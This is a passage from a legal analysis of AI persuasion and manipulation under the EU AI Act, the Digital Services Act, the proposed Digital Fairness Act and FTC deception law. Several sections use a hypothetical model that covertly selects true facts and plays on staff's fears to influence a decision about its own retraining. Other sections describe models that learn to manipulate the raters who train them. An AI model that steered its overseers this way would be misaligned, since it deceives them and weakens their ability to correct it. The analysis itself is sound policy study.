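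Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. The rule isn't limited to purchases, but it applies only to platforms, and it doesn't apply to practices that the directive or EU data protection law already covers.

### How accurate statements mislead

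Under the directive, a practice that gives factually correct information can still be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive. The FTC reaches the same result by judging an advertisement on its net impression.

Suppose a newspaper website runs an article called "Six things to check before you buy a mattress". All six pieces of advice are sound, but a mattress company paid for the article and chose them because its own product does well on each. It left out durability, on which the product does badly. A reader who takes the article for journalism will assume that someone looked at everything that matters and picked the most important points, and will conclude that durability isn't worth checking. The reader gets this belief from what the format implies about how the six points were chosen, not from any statement in the article.

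A label works by removing that assumption. Readers who know that a mattress company paid for the list expect it to be one-sided and can look elsewhere for what it omits. The label doesn't cover durability, and generally it doesn't have to. The FTC accepts that many omissions are lawful even when the information would have helped consumers. Consumer law lets advertisers be partial as long as people can tell that they are advertising, and relies on competitors, reviewers and consumers' own scepticism to make up for what the advertising leaves out.

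In version B of the fictional case, where the model hides how it chose its true statements, the staff are in the same position as the mattress reader. A notice of intent would help them, but less than it helps a shopper. A shopper can easily find another mattress company, while the staff may have no other system that has as much information about the question.

### Advertising inside chatbots

A chatbot can merge an advertisement into advice more thoroughly than a newspaper can. Someone who asks which mattress suits a bad back may get one answer, with no list of alternatives and nothing to separate the advice from the sponsor's message.

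American regulators can address paid chatbot recommendations through general consumer law. The FTC applies its principle regardless of the medium, and its reasoning about search engines also fits chatbots, because people who ask a chatbot for a recommendation also expect it to rest on impartial criteria. If a payment affected the answer, the operator should have to disclose this clearly and next to the recommendation. Disclosing it in the terms of service, or after the customer has followed the link, would not be enough. A label saying that the speaker is an AI wouldn't reveal the payment, and might make the answer seem more impartial than a salesperson's.

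The FTC also treats an opinion as deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it or misrepresents the basis for it. The FTC could apply the second test to a chatbot without settling the hard question of whether a language model honestly holds an opinion. If the chatbot presents a mattress as the best one for the customer's back, but ranked it first because its maker pays a commission, the answer misrepresents the basis for the recommendation.

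The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which include bots in the definition of an endorser, were still in force in June 2026. Harder cases include a chatbot that favours its developer's own products without any payment, which users may or may not expect, and one that has picked up a preference for a brand from its training data. In the second case, there is no sponsor to name, and possibly nobody knows about the preference.

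In the EU, a recommendation with undisclosed sponsorship would conflict with Article 7(2) and possibly the blacklist. A later amendment added undisclosed paid ranking in search results to the blacklist, but whether a chatbot's written answer counts as a search result is debatable.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the 2005 directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A regulation applies directly across the EU, whereas each of the 27 member states had to write the directive into its own national law. The proposal also adds nearly twenty new obligations. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take their positions.

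According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, the EU proposal would keep the general ban on unfair practices and the rules on misleading actions and omissions, and would lengthen the blacklist of banned practices. It would add specific rules against "dark patterns", which are interface designs that pressure or steer people into decisions they would not otherwise make, such as a false claim that a product has almost sold out. Influencers would have to disclose commercial content clearly. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* reports that the plan would also restrict personalised advertising and pricing that target minors or use sensitive data. Under a companion proposal, the Commission could investigate some large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

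Consumers would also gain a right to communicate with a human in customer service and clearer rights when an AI agent buys things for them, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). The rights concerning AI agents cover systems that act for the consumer rather than systems that try to influence the consumer, although a shopping assistant that takes commission could easily do both. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but leave open whether it would protect consumers well when AI agents or personalised prices are involved.

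The restriction on personalisation is the most interesting part for AI persuasion because it concerns how a message is tailored to its recipient. It would restrict certain kinds of tailoring, but it would not require traders to explain the tailoring that remains lawful.

### A trader, a consumer and a transaction

All the consumer rules above assume a seller, a potential buyer, and an influence on the buyer's choice. The buyer doesn't have to complete a purchase. For the FTC, it can be enough that a disguised advertisement got people to engage with it when they would otherwise have ignored it. But the FTC's policy on disguised advertisements covers only commercial speech, and the European directive only commercial practices towards consumers.

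There are good reasons for this limit. Commercial deception usually costs people money, which a court can measure and order a company to repay, as JDI had to. It is normally easy to identify who must disclose, because the company that gains from the sale either wrote the message or paid for it. Payments also leave records, so an investigator can establish far more reliably that a mattress company bought an article than that a columnist had a hidden motive for writing one. A general duty to reveal persuasive intent would cover sermons, op-eds and arguments over dinner. Most people already expect persuasion in those settings, and giving an official the power to police undeclared motives there would be dangerous. American courts are also much more willing to accept compulsory disclosure in commerce than elsewhere, as the dispute over bot labels showed.

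But people make many of their most important decisions outside any market. If the Reddit experimenters had been selling subscriptions, theirs would have been a fairly ordinary consumer case, though the harm to readers' judgement is much the same either way. A sale mostly adds a way to measure the harm and someone to hold liable for it.

The FTC's enforcement priorities strengthen this objection. The FTC examines a deception case closely before bringing it when the product is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers who depend on repeat custom have little reason to lie. A decision about whether to retrain an AI model, by contrast, may be rare and have serious consequences if wrong, and staff may not learn for a long time, if ever, that the model misled them. By the FTC's reasoning, it is among the decisions that most need protection against deception, but it involves no consumer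 purchase.

Limiting the law to commercial persuasion is easier to defend for speech among the public than for speech inside an AI company. A rule for everyone would burden a lot of innocent argument, and it would often be unclear whom to hold responsible. Inside an AI company, the developer that trained the model is known, and no private citizen has to account for their motives. But a claim there would lack a harm that a court could recognise, since the staff have lost no money and may never find out what they would have decided without the model's influence.

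## When does the EU AI Act ban persuasion as manipulation?

Unlike consumer law, the EU's AI Act can apply to manipulation where nobody is selling anything. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain manipulative AI systems whatever kind of decision they distort, such as a purchase, a vote or a choice about medical treatment. But the ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, a condition that consumer law doesn't set.

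The provision is a single long sentence, and most of the detail on how to apply it comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published the text two days after the ban took effect and formally adopted it that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Paul, Weiss nevertheless predicts in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) that authorities and courts will find them persuasive.

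### What an authority has to prove

The February text lists four conditions, and an authority has to establish all of them:

1. Someone placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system deployed a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique had the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, that is, of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and so changing what they decide.
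4. The distorted behaviour caused significant harm to those people or to others, or was reasonably likely to.

The technique must also plausibly cause the harm by distorting a decision. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this as a fifth condition.

The ban applies to providers, who develop a system and place it on the market or put it into service, and to deployers, who use a system under their own authority. A company that builds a system and then uses it in-house can be both. The Act excludes research and testing done before a system is placed on the market or put into service. The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation, and deployers not to bypass them.

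The Commission interprets material distortion much as EU consumer law does, so a likely effect on decisions is enough to qualify. But if a system tailors its manipulation to one person, an authority may consider the effect on that person instead of on the average member of the target group. This removes the main weakness of the average-consumer test.

The Commission also says that to make an informed decision, people should understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour. Taken literally, this means someone could know everything about a choice and still not make an informed decision, because they don't know how the system is steering them.

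The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, an authority considers its severity and scale, how vulnerable the affected people are, whether the damage is lasting or reversible, and whether small effects add up. A bruise normally isn't significant, but emotional dependence on a companion app might be, especially if it contributes to suicidal behaviour. The harm can also fall on someone other than the person the system manipulated. If a chatbot deceived an engineer into skipping a safety check on a bridge, injuries to people who later crossed it would count.

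The ban covers harm to society in general less clearly. The Commission mentions such harm mainly as something that can accompany harm to people's health or finances. EU data protection law has special rules for automated decisions that have a "significant effect" on someone. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that automated profiling for political targeting could have such an effect on citizens without causing significant harm under the AI Act.

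### Three kinds of technique

The Commission originally proposed banning only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour even when that is not their objective. The Act doesn't define any of the three terms, so the Commission defined them in its guidelines.

A subliminal technique influences people without their being aware of the influence, how it works or its effect on them. The classic example is an image flashed in a video too briefly for viewers to notice. A text chatbot can't do that, but the Commission's list of subliminal techniques also includes misdirection, which is drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. Read broadly, this would cover the sponsored article on mattresses that left out durability, and a good deal of ordinary rhetoric.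 Authorities probably won't read it that broadly, because the Commission tells them to interpret the bans narrowly given the heavy fines.

A technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence people, or objectively aims to influence them, in a way that undermines their autonomy. Such techniques typically exploit a cognitive bias or a psychological weakness. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses a person's personal data to write them messages so persuasive that they create significant harm. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist.

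A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. For example, a chatbot might imitate a relative's voice to run a scam.

Several researchers have complained that these terms are vague. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that scholars disagree about what all three mean. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots, points out that neither Article 5 nor earlier EU law defines subliminal techniques. The guidelines now define them, and the Commission could draw on a long-standing EU ban on subliminal advertising in broadcasting. But the Future of Privacy Forum finds some of the Commission's criteria highly subjective, such as the one that says a subliminal technique may influence how people form values and opinions, as well as what they decide. Investigators can check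 whether someone bought a product much more easily than whether a chatbot changed that person's values.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on misleading output from generative AI, argues that the Act relies too heavily on accuracy, and so misses output that contains no errors but still leaves people with a false picture. This criticism is too strong for the guidelines, which count misleading information as well as false information among deceptive techniques. In discussing material distortion, the Commission also cites consumer cases in which accurate information misled people because of how it was presented. But the paper is probably right about fluent, plausible answers that mislead by accident, since the guidelines treat accidents leniently.

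Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It doesn't require any particular technique, but the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The significant-harm condition still applies. The ban could cover an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous climbs. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely. A fear of seeming callous, which the model exploits in version C of the fictional case, wouldn't count either. Article 5(1)(a) may cover the exploitation of such weaknesses if its own conditions are met.

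### Manipulation that nobody intended

The word "purposefully" seems to require that a person intended to manipulate. *Beyond Accuracy* interprets it this way, arguing that it implies "absolute proof of manipulative purpose". If so, the ban would rarely apply to a generative model, because its developer could usually say truthfully that nobody meant it to manipulate anyone.

The Commission disagrees and reads the ban as covering AI systems that manipulate people even when no human intends them to. It reasons that the Act prohibits systems that deploy certain techniques, regardless of who or what is responsible for them. The objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, since the Act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit objectives that nobody programmed. If there is no objective of distorting behaviour, the effect of distorting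 it is enough.

The Commission says a system might learn to manipulate from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, or from human feedback. In feedback training, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they preferred. This rewards whatever the raters approve of, which is usually but not always a good answer. If flattery or false confidence earns a better rating than a plain reply, training reinforces it, even if nobody at the company intends or notices this. The company also uses the raters' judgements to correct the model, so the model may learn manipulation by influencing the people who assess it.

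The guidelines illustrate unintended manipulation with a well-being chatbot. Its provider intends it to encourage healthy habits, but it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could lead to a heart attack. The Commission would apply the ban if the provider had failed to take appropriate precautions, even though it intended no harm.

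The ban exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission is similarly lenient about hallucinations, the false statements generative models make by accident. A provider is in a stronger position if it has warned users about them, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health care and elections.

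This exception is hard to apply because learned and incidental manipulation can both be unintended, and the Commission offers no clear test for telling them apart. A sensible test would be whether the behaviour recurs because it works. A model that occasionally overstates its confidence is making mistakes, but one that does so mainly when a user is about to disagree has probably learned to do it. An investigator would have to examine many conversations to find this pattern, and a user who complains will usually have seen only their own.

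*Manipulation and the AI Act* offers another interpretation of intention, based on a 2023 draft of the Act's preamble, in which the test is whether the harm results from the AI system's manipulation and was reasonably foreseeable. Similarly, under the guidelines, authorities should consider what the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen and what it did to prevent the harm. A provider isn't responsible if a user becomes depressed because of life events the provider couldn't have known about. The ban therefore works more like negligence law than fraud law, which suits systems that learn things their makers don't fully control.

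### Where lawful persuasion ends

The Commission uses "lawful persuasion" for influence that respects people's autonomy and falls outside the ban. Its description contains four main elements:

- The persuader explains the AI system's objectives and how it functions.
- The information is relevant and accurate.
- People know that there is an attempt to influence them.
- They can freely choose whether to accept it, and in some cases this requires their consent.

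Explaining the system's objectives amounts to intent disclosure, and explaining how it functions could include disclosure of means. California's bot statute requires much less. But the Commission is describing what a provider can safely do, and a provider that does less hasn't necessarily broken the law.

The imaginary chatbot that campaigns for a bypass is persuading lawfully if it states its goal, gives accurate traffic figures and explains why it chose those figures for this reader. If its operator removes the notice about its goal and the explanation but keeps the figures, the chatbot no longer fits the description of lawful persuasion, because readers don't know what it is campaigning for. It probably isn't illegal under Article 5 either. An authority would struggle to show that selected traffic figures had seriously impaired anyone's judgement, and it would then have to find significant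 harm. This leaves a large area of influence that is neither open nor prohibited.

The description can't be a strict requirement, because most advertising would fail it. Few advertisements explain how a system chose them for a particular viewer. Yet recital 29 says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves, and the Commission accepts advertisements that use AI to personalise content if they don't subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways.

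Whether persuasion can include emotional appeals is also disputed. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* reports that the legal researcher Théo Antunes distinguishes five ways AI systems influence people and reserves the word "persuasion" for attempts to convince by logical reasoning. The Commission allows appeals to emotion as well as reason, so the bypass chatbot could show a truthful photograph of a crash on the old road. Antunes's definition is tidier, but it seems too strict as a guide to what people should be free to say, because a frightening crash may also be a good reason to build a road.

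The Commission also says that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This test is less useful than the other elements. A charity that openly asks for money is not manipulating donors, even though giving leaves them worse off financially, and a system can use hidden techniques on people for their own good.

Consent can make even a subliminal technique acceptable. The Commission describes a system that uses such techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. The system isn't manipulative if it operates transparently and users freely agree to it. Users don't need to notice each cue, because they know in advance that there will be cues and what they are for. An AI developer could likewise tell its staff in advance that a model will tailor its arguments to them, and why.

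Disclosure doesn't guarantee that a system is lawful, however. The Commission says visible labels on chatbots and AI-generated fakes help reduce the risk of deception, but that in some cases deceptive content may distort people's behaviour despite a notice, and the ban could then still apply. Under California's SB 1001, a person who uses a bot can avoid liability by clearly labelling it, but a provider in the EU can't rely on a label to make a technique lawful if people are unable to resist it.

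### The chatbot that stops people smoking

The Commission's guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier lifestyle and away from habits such as smoking. Some users feel physical discomfort and stress as they quit. The Commission concludes that the ban doesn't apply because the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm. It reasons that the discomfort is temporary and unavoidable and that the long-term benefits outweigh it.

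This chatbot would fail several of the Commission's own tests for lawful persuasion. Subliminal techniques work because people don't notice them, and nothing in the example indicates that users agreed to them. The Commission remarks that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits", which implies that it does promote those in a hidden way. A user who stops smoking because of it may well have made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Only the lack of significant harm keeps the chatbot outside the ban. (Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission says that subliminal techniques in psychological treatment require the patient's explicit consent, so it is odd that consent plays no part here.)

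There are good reasons for the ban to require harm. Without that condition, it would cover some useful deception, such as the fake phishing emails that companies send to train staff to recognise real ones. The Commission relies on the harm condition to permit these emails. Harm is also easier for authorities to observe than a loss of autonomy. And a practice that Article 5 doesn't ban may still break another law. If a company used the same hidden techniques to sell nicotine gum, consumer law could apply without proof of significant harm.

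The case against the Act's "significant harm" threshold starts from the idea that manipulation wrongs people even when it turns out well for them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues that manipulation always causes process harm, because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate, and may also cause outcome harm. The Act mainly counts outcome harm. To capture more of the problem, the researchers measured process harm through a model's tendency to use manipulative cues, and they included bad outcomes that fall short of "significant harm".

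They also worried that small harms to individuals might add up to a large harm to society. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by telling authorities to consider cumulative effects and how many people a system affects, but they also say that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. A chatbot that slightly misled ten million people might therefore escape the ban, although the same total harm concentrated on a few thousand people would be a strong case for applying it.

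A threshold based on harm also requires somebody to decide what counts as a benefit. The smoking example seems easy because hardly anyone disputes that quitting is good for a smoker. If the chatbot secretly steered people away from eating meat, or towards having children, its operator might be just as sincere, but many users would deny that the result was an improvement. As long as the influence causes no harm that an authority can prove, the operator or the system can decide the question for users without their knowledge. When people oversee a model, disagreement about what is good may be the whole reason for the conversation, and a model that secretly steers them takes away their chance to judge its view for themselves.

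On balance, the harm threshold makes sense for a ban that carries very large fines, but the reasons for it are much weaker for a duty to disclose. An employer can tell staff that it runs phishing tests without saying when, and explain each one afterwards. The smoking chatbot could ask its users beforehand whether they want subliminal help, as the language-learning system does. A disclosure duty without a harm threshold would be a small burden on either, and it would let smokers decide whether to accept that help.

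EU legislators have not always required proof of significant harm. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes these bans as depending on what a system is for, what output is foreseeable and whether its safeguards are adequate. The bans describe the forbidden images and require no proof that harm followed. This approach is easier to apply to images than to manipulation, because an investigator can look at a picture and see whether it fits the description.

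The proposed EU KIDS Act, which the Commission published on 17 September 2026 to protect children online, takes another approach. Zarkos (2026) explains in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* that it would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. An authority would not have to connect the design to a particular distorted decision and then to significant harm. Roeingh (2026) says in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the AI Act's manipulation ban wasn't designed with such relationships in mind, but he also asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. Replacing "significant harm" with "dependency" would lower the threshold for a violation, but the rule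 would not be much clearer.

### Fines and enforcement

Violations of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and EU institutions face fines of up to €1.5 million. These penalties have applied since August 2025, six months after the bans themselves took effect.

The Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it did not suspend or defer the prohibitions already in force. William Fry's account of the changes to Article 5 lists only the new bans on sexual material and related provisions, with no change to the wording on manipulation.

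National authorities enforce the bans for most AI systems. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office oversees systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include many of the best-known chatbots. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 29 August 2026. The requests concerned the safety of general-purpose models, copyright and summaries of training data, not the ban on manipulation. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any authority had fined a company or issued a decision under Article 5(1)(a) or (b).

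Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority, but people who never notice the deception won't, as with California's bot law. The bans on sexual material are easier to police because an app that undresses people in photographs has to advertise what it does to attract customers. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that on 2 December 2026, the day these bans took effect, the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps available through their services.

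Insiders are better placed than users to detect manipulation, because they may see a system's instructions, training records and large numbers of its conversations. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a confidential whistleblower tool and an ordinary complaints tool that accompanied the start of enforcement in August 2026.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to look for manipulation themselves, whether or not a victim notices it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks they must address. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that the voluntary code of practice for these models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, so a developer could follow the code and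 still pay little attention to hidden influence that seems harmless.

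## What must an AI system disclose under the EU AI Act?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI system. A provider that omits a required notice violates the Article even if its chatbot was honest and nobody was harmed by talking to it. A breach of the Act's ban on manipulation is much harder to establish, because an authority has to link a technique to a distorted decision and then to significant harm.

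The European Commission's *Article 50*, an official online copy of the provision, sets out the whole disclosure duty in two sentences. These include exceptions for cases where it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI and for systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, such as an AI undercover agent.

Most of the detail comes from guidelines C(2026) 5054, which the Commission issued on 20 July 2026 (European Commission, *Annex to the Communication to the Commission*, 2026). Like the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, they are not binding (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). In a covering note, the Commission postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready and said the guidelines would apply only from then (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The duty itself took effect regardless of this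 delay.

Article 50 contains three other duties. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers don't have to mark an agent's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it produces before it answers. Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it. Organisations must also label deep fakes. They must label AI-written text too if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Text on a company's internal network doesn't count as published.

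### Which systems owe a notice

The European Commission breaks Article 50(1) into four elements, all of which must be present:

1. There is an AI system. Out-of-office emails and simple rule-based replies don't count.
2. The provider intends the system to interact with people, meaning that each side can respond to the other. One question and one answer are enough, and the system may start the exchange. A spam filter doesn't interact in this sense.
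3. The interaction is direct, so the system itself communicates with the person, usually in something close to real time.
4. The other party is a natural person, which in law means a human being. Professionals count as well as consumers, but another machine doesn't.

The duty falls on the provider, including any organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use. It also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output.

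Operators will probably argue most about whether an interaction is direct. If an employee uses an AI tool to help her write to a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee and needs no notice. A company might therefore try to avoid the duty by putting a nominal human in front of every chatbot, but the Commission says that the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove it. Where a service mixes human and AI replies, the AI replies need a notice unless people have properly reviewed and sent them "as the main interlocutors". The Commission doesn't define proper review, but somebody who approves two hundred messages an hour probably wouldn't qualify.

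The Zurich researchers' claim to have checked every Reddit comment by hand would have helped them less under the EU Act than under California's definition of a bot, because the model wrote the arguments and it's hard to see the researchers as the main interlocutors. A better defence would have been the Act's exclusion for AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, researchers who build a voice system to test whether people can tell it from a human don't have to disclose that it's an AI. The Zurich team could have argued that its system was equally a research tool. Research ethics and data protection rules would still have applied.

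Article 50(1) also doesn't require notice of one-way influence, such as when a decision-support system displays a recommendation that the reader can't reply to. Such a system could still affect the decision a good deal, particularly if the reader can't ask why it ranked one option first.

### The form of the notice

The notice has to inform people explicitly that the other party is artificial. Under the guidelines, it is clear if people can easily notice and understand it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from the information around it. It must reach each person no later than their first interaction with the system, and providers must adapt it for children and people with disabilities where the system is likely to meet them. Otherwise, providers can choose the method. These are some of the European Commission's examples:

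| Notice | Normally enough on its own? |
| --- | --- |
| A prominent label reading "You are interacting with an AI system" | Yes |
| A spoken opening, "This is an AI-powered assistant" | Yes |
| A distinctive tone during a call | No |
| A clause in the terms and conditions | No |
| A watermark that only software can read | No |
| A generic reference to an "assistant" | No |
| A general statement that "Services on this website use AI" | No |
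| "This system uses LLMs" (large language models) | No |

One prominent notice is likely to be enough in most cases. The Commission doesn't want notices everywhere, because people stop noticing a banner that appears on every page. But it thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as conversations with children or other vulnerable people, financial, legal and health advice, and AI companions that users may become attached to. The Commission sets no interval, whereas New York requires companion chatbots to repeat their notice every three hours. The European approach lets a provider time reminders for when they are useful, but makes it harder to tell when a provider has broken the rule.

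The system must also disclose that it's an AI whenever somebody asks what it is. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) summarizes this as a duty to answer honestly. Meta's chatbot chef Max would have breached this duty by insisting to reporters that it was real, even though the conversation began with an AI label. California's AB 410 would have imposed a similar duty.

The guidelines go further than that bill by requiring disclosure when a person hasn't asked but seems likely to be misled. For instance, if a user invites a companion chatbot to meet her for coffee, the system should probably tell her it is an AI, even if it displayed a label when she signed up.

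### AI agents and the people behind them

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as booking travel, answering letters or negotiating a contract. In paragraph 31, the European Commission says that providers must design agents to disclose both that they are AI and whom they act for. If the imaginary Bypass Campaign sends an agent to email residents, its emails should state that an AI wrote them and that it acts for the campaign.

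Providers often can't predict whom an agent will interact with. When they can't, they should build and instruct it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. (DLA Piper describes this as wherever such contact is possible, which is stricter than the Commission's wording.) The Commission also wants agents to prove their identity where feasible. It suggests digital credentials that record an agent's identity and what it is authorized to do, since anyone can claim in an email to act for the Bypass Campaign.

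Agents should also identify themselves to the people instructing them, both at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation, including when they rely on the output of other AI systems. A person who gives an agent a task normally knows that it's an AI, but if its request to approve a payment arrives among messages from colleagues, a manager in a hurry could assume that a colleague had already checked it. A label on the request would help prevent that mistake, though the manager still wouldn't know why the agent favoured this supplier or which cheaper ones it left out.

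These rules for agents go beyond the text of Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn "that they are interacting with an AI system". A provider whose agent disclosed that it was an AI, but not whom it represented, could argue in court that it had complied. The Commission bases its reading on the need for accountability when people delegate authority to software. This reading has some merit, because recital 132 of the Act says that the notice should help people make informed decisions, and it's hard to negotiate sensibly without knowing whom the agent represents.

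The Commission reads the Act more literally on emotion recognition, however, saying that deployers need not explain why they use the system because the Act doesn't require it. The same reasoning would remove the duty to name an agent's principal. EU legislators can also require this kind of disclosure expressly, as they did when they required political advertisements to include their sponsors' names. The Commission's reading therefore looks vulnerable if a company challenges a fine based on it. Most providers will probably follow it anyway, since naming the principal is easy and authorities are likely to start from the guidelines.

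### When the AI is obvious

No notice is needed if it would be obvious to an average person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission bases this standard on the "average consumer" in consumer law, and it expects the provider to show that the exception applies.

The provider first has to identify who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience. It then considers how much an average member of that group would know and notice. The provider must assume less knowledge and attention if children or elderly people are likely to use the system, and can assume more if only specialists can use it.

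The European Commission reads the exception restrictively because it takes away people's right to be told. It isn't enough that most people know chatbots exist, since they may not recognise one when they meet it. The Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and gives these examples:

- coding assistants and code-review chatbots available only to professional developers
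- internal assistants for properly trained staff who understand AI and know they are using it
- diagnostic assistants for trained health professionals
- AI in home appliances that only helps to operate the appliance
- computer-controlled characters in a single-player game where everyone can tell that no other human is taking part

The exemption for obvious AI interactions doesn't cover a helpdesk chatbot, because customers may think a person is replying. It also doesn't cover a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

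The exemption in the coding assistant example covers only assistants available exclusively to professionals. Elsewhere, the Commission lists coding agents among the systems that require a notice, presumably because anyone can subscribe to many coding tools. A provider that sells to hobbyists as well as software companies can't assume that every customer has a professional's knowledge.

The example of internal assistants, which matters most for overseers, depends on staff training. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, instead requires them to take measures to support staff in developing that understanding. An organisation that relies on the exception should therefore be able to show that its staff were properly trained, and not assume they were because the Act mentions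 AI literacy.

The exception for obvious AI could also remove more than it should. If Article 50(1) doesn't apply, neither do the extra disclosures that the Commission derives from it, including the name of an agent's principal. But people can recognise an AI without knowing whom it represents. A trained buyer may see at once that an offer comes from a negotiating agent, yet not know which of two rival suppliers the agent represents. It would make more sense to excuse the provider only from disclosing what is obvious. The Article doesn't provide for this, because its text never mentions the principal.

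### Persuasive intent

Article 50(1) does not require a provider to disclose that its system is trying to persuade people. The Bypass Campaign could put "You are interacting with an AI system" above its chatbot without saying that the chatbot is meant to win support for the road. If the chatbot is an agent, the guidelines also require the campaign's name, from which many residents will guess the goal. They still don't require the campaign to disclose that the chatbot leads with the arguments that have worked best on commuters.

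Two passages in the European Commission's guidelines might support a broader duty to disclose a chatbot's aims, but neither clearly requires it. In the first, the Commission says that notices should avoid any risk of deception or manipulation before and throughout the interaction. In the second, it rejects purely technical notices, such as the one about LLMs, because they don't explain "the function or implications of the system for the user". A lawyer could argue from the second passage that a campaigning chatbot must disclose that it is campaigning, since that is its function. But the Commission also approves the notice "You are interacting with an AI system", which doesn't explain any function. The first passage concerns how to tell people that the system is artificial, and doesn't require telling them its aims.

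This is hard to reconcile with the Article's purpose. According to Recital 132, people should be able to judge how far to trust the system's output. Knowing that an AI produced the chatbot's traffic figures helps a resident do that, but knowing that a road campaign had chosen them would help more.

EU law requires some disclosure of means for other kinds of AI system. The Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to explain the main parameters their recommender systems use to rank content, such as news stories in a feed. Article 50 of the AI Act imposes no similar requirement for a chatbot that picks six facts out of sixty, although a user is more likely to take its selection as an answer to their question.

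Consumer law fills part of this gap because it applies alongside Article 50. A trader that labels its system as AI must still disclose its commercial purpose where consumer law requires it.

Meeting the transparency duties in Article 50 doesn't make a practice lawful under Article 5. The European Commission cites recital 137 of the Act, which says that compliance with those duties does not indicate that using the system is lawful. An employer who tells staff that software is reading their emotions may have given the notice that Article 50(3) requires, but the Act still prohibits most emotion recognition at work. Likewise, labelling a chatbot doesn't make it lawful if it breaks the ban on manipulation.

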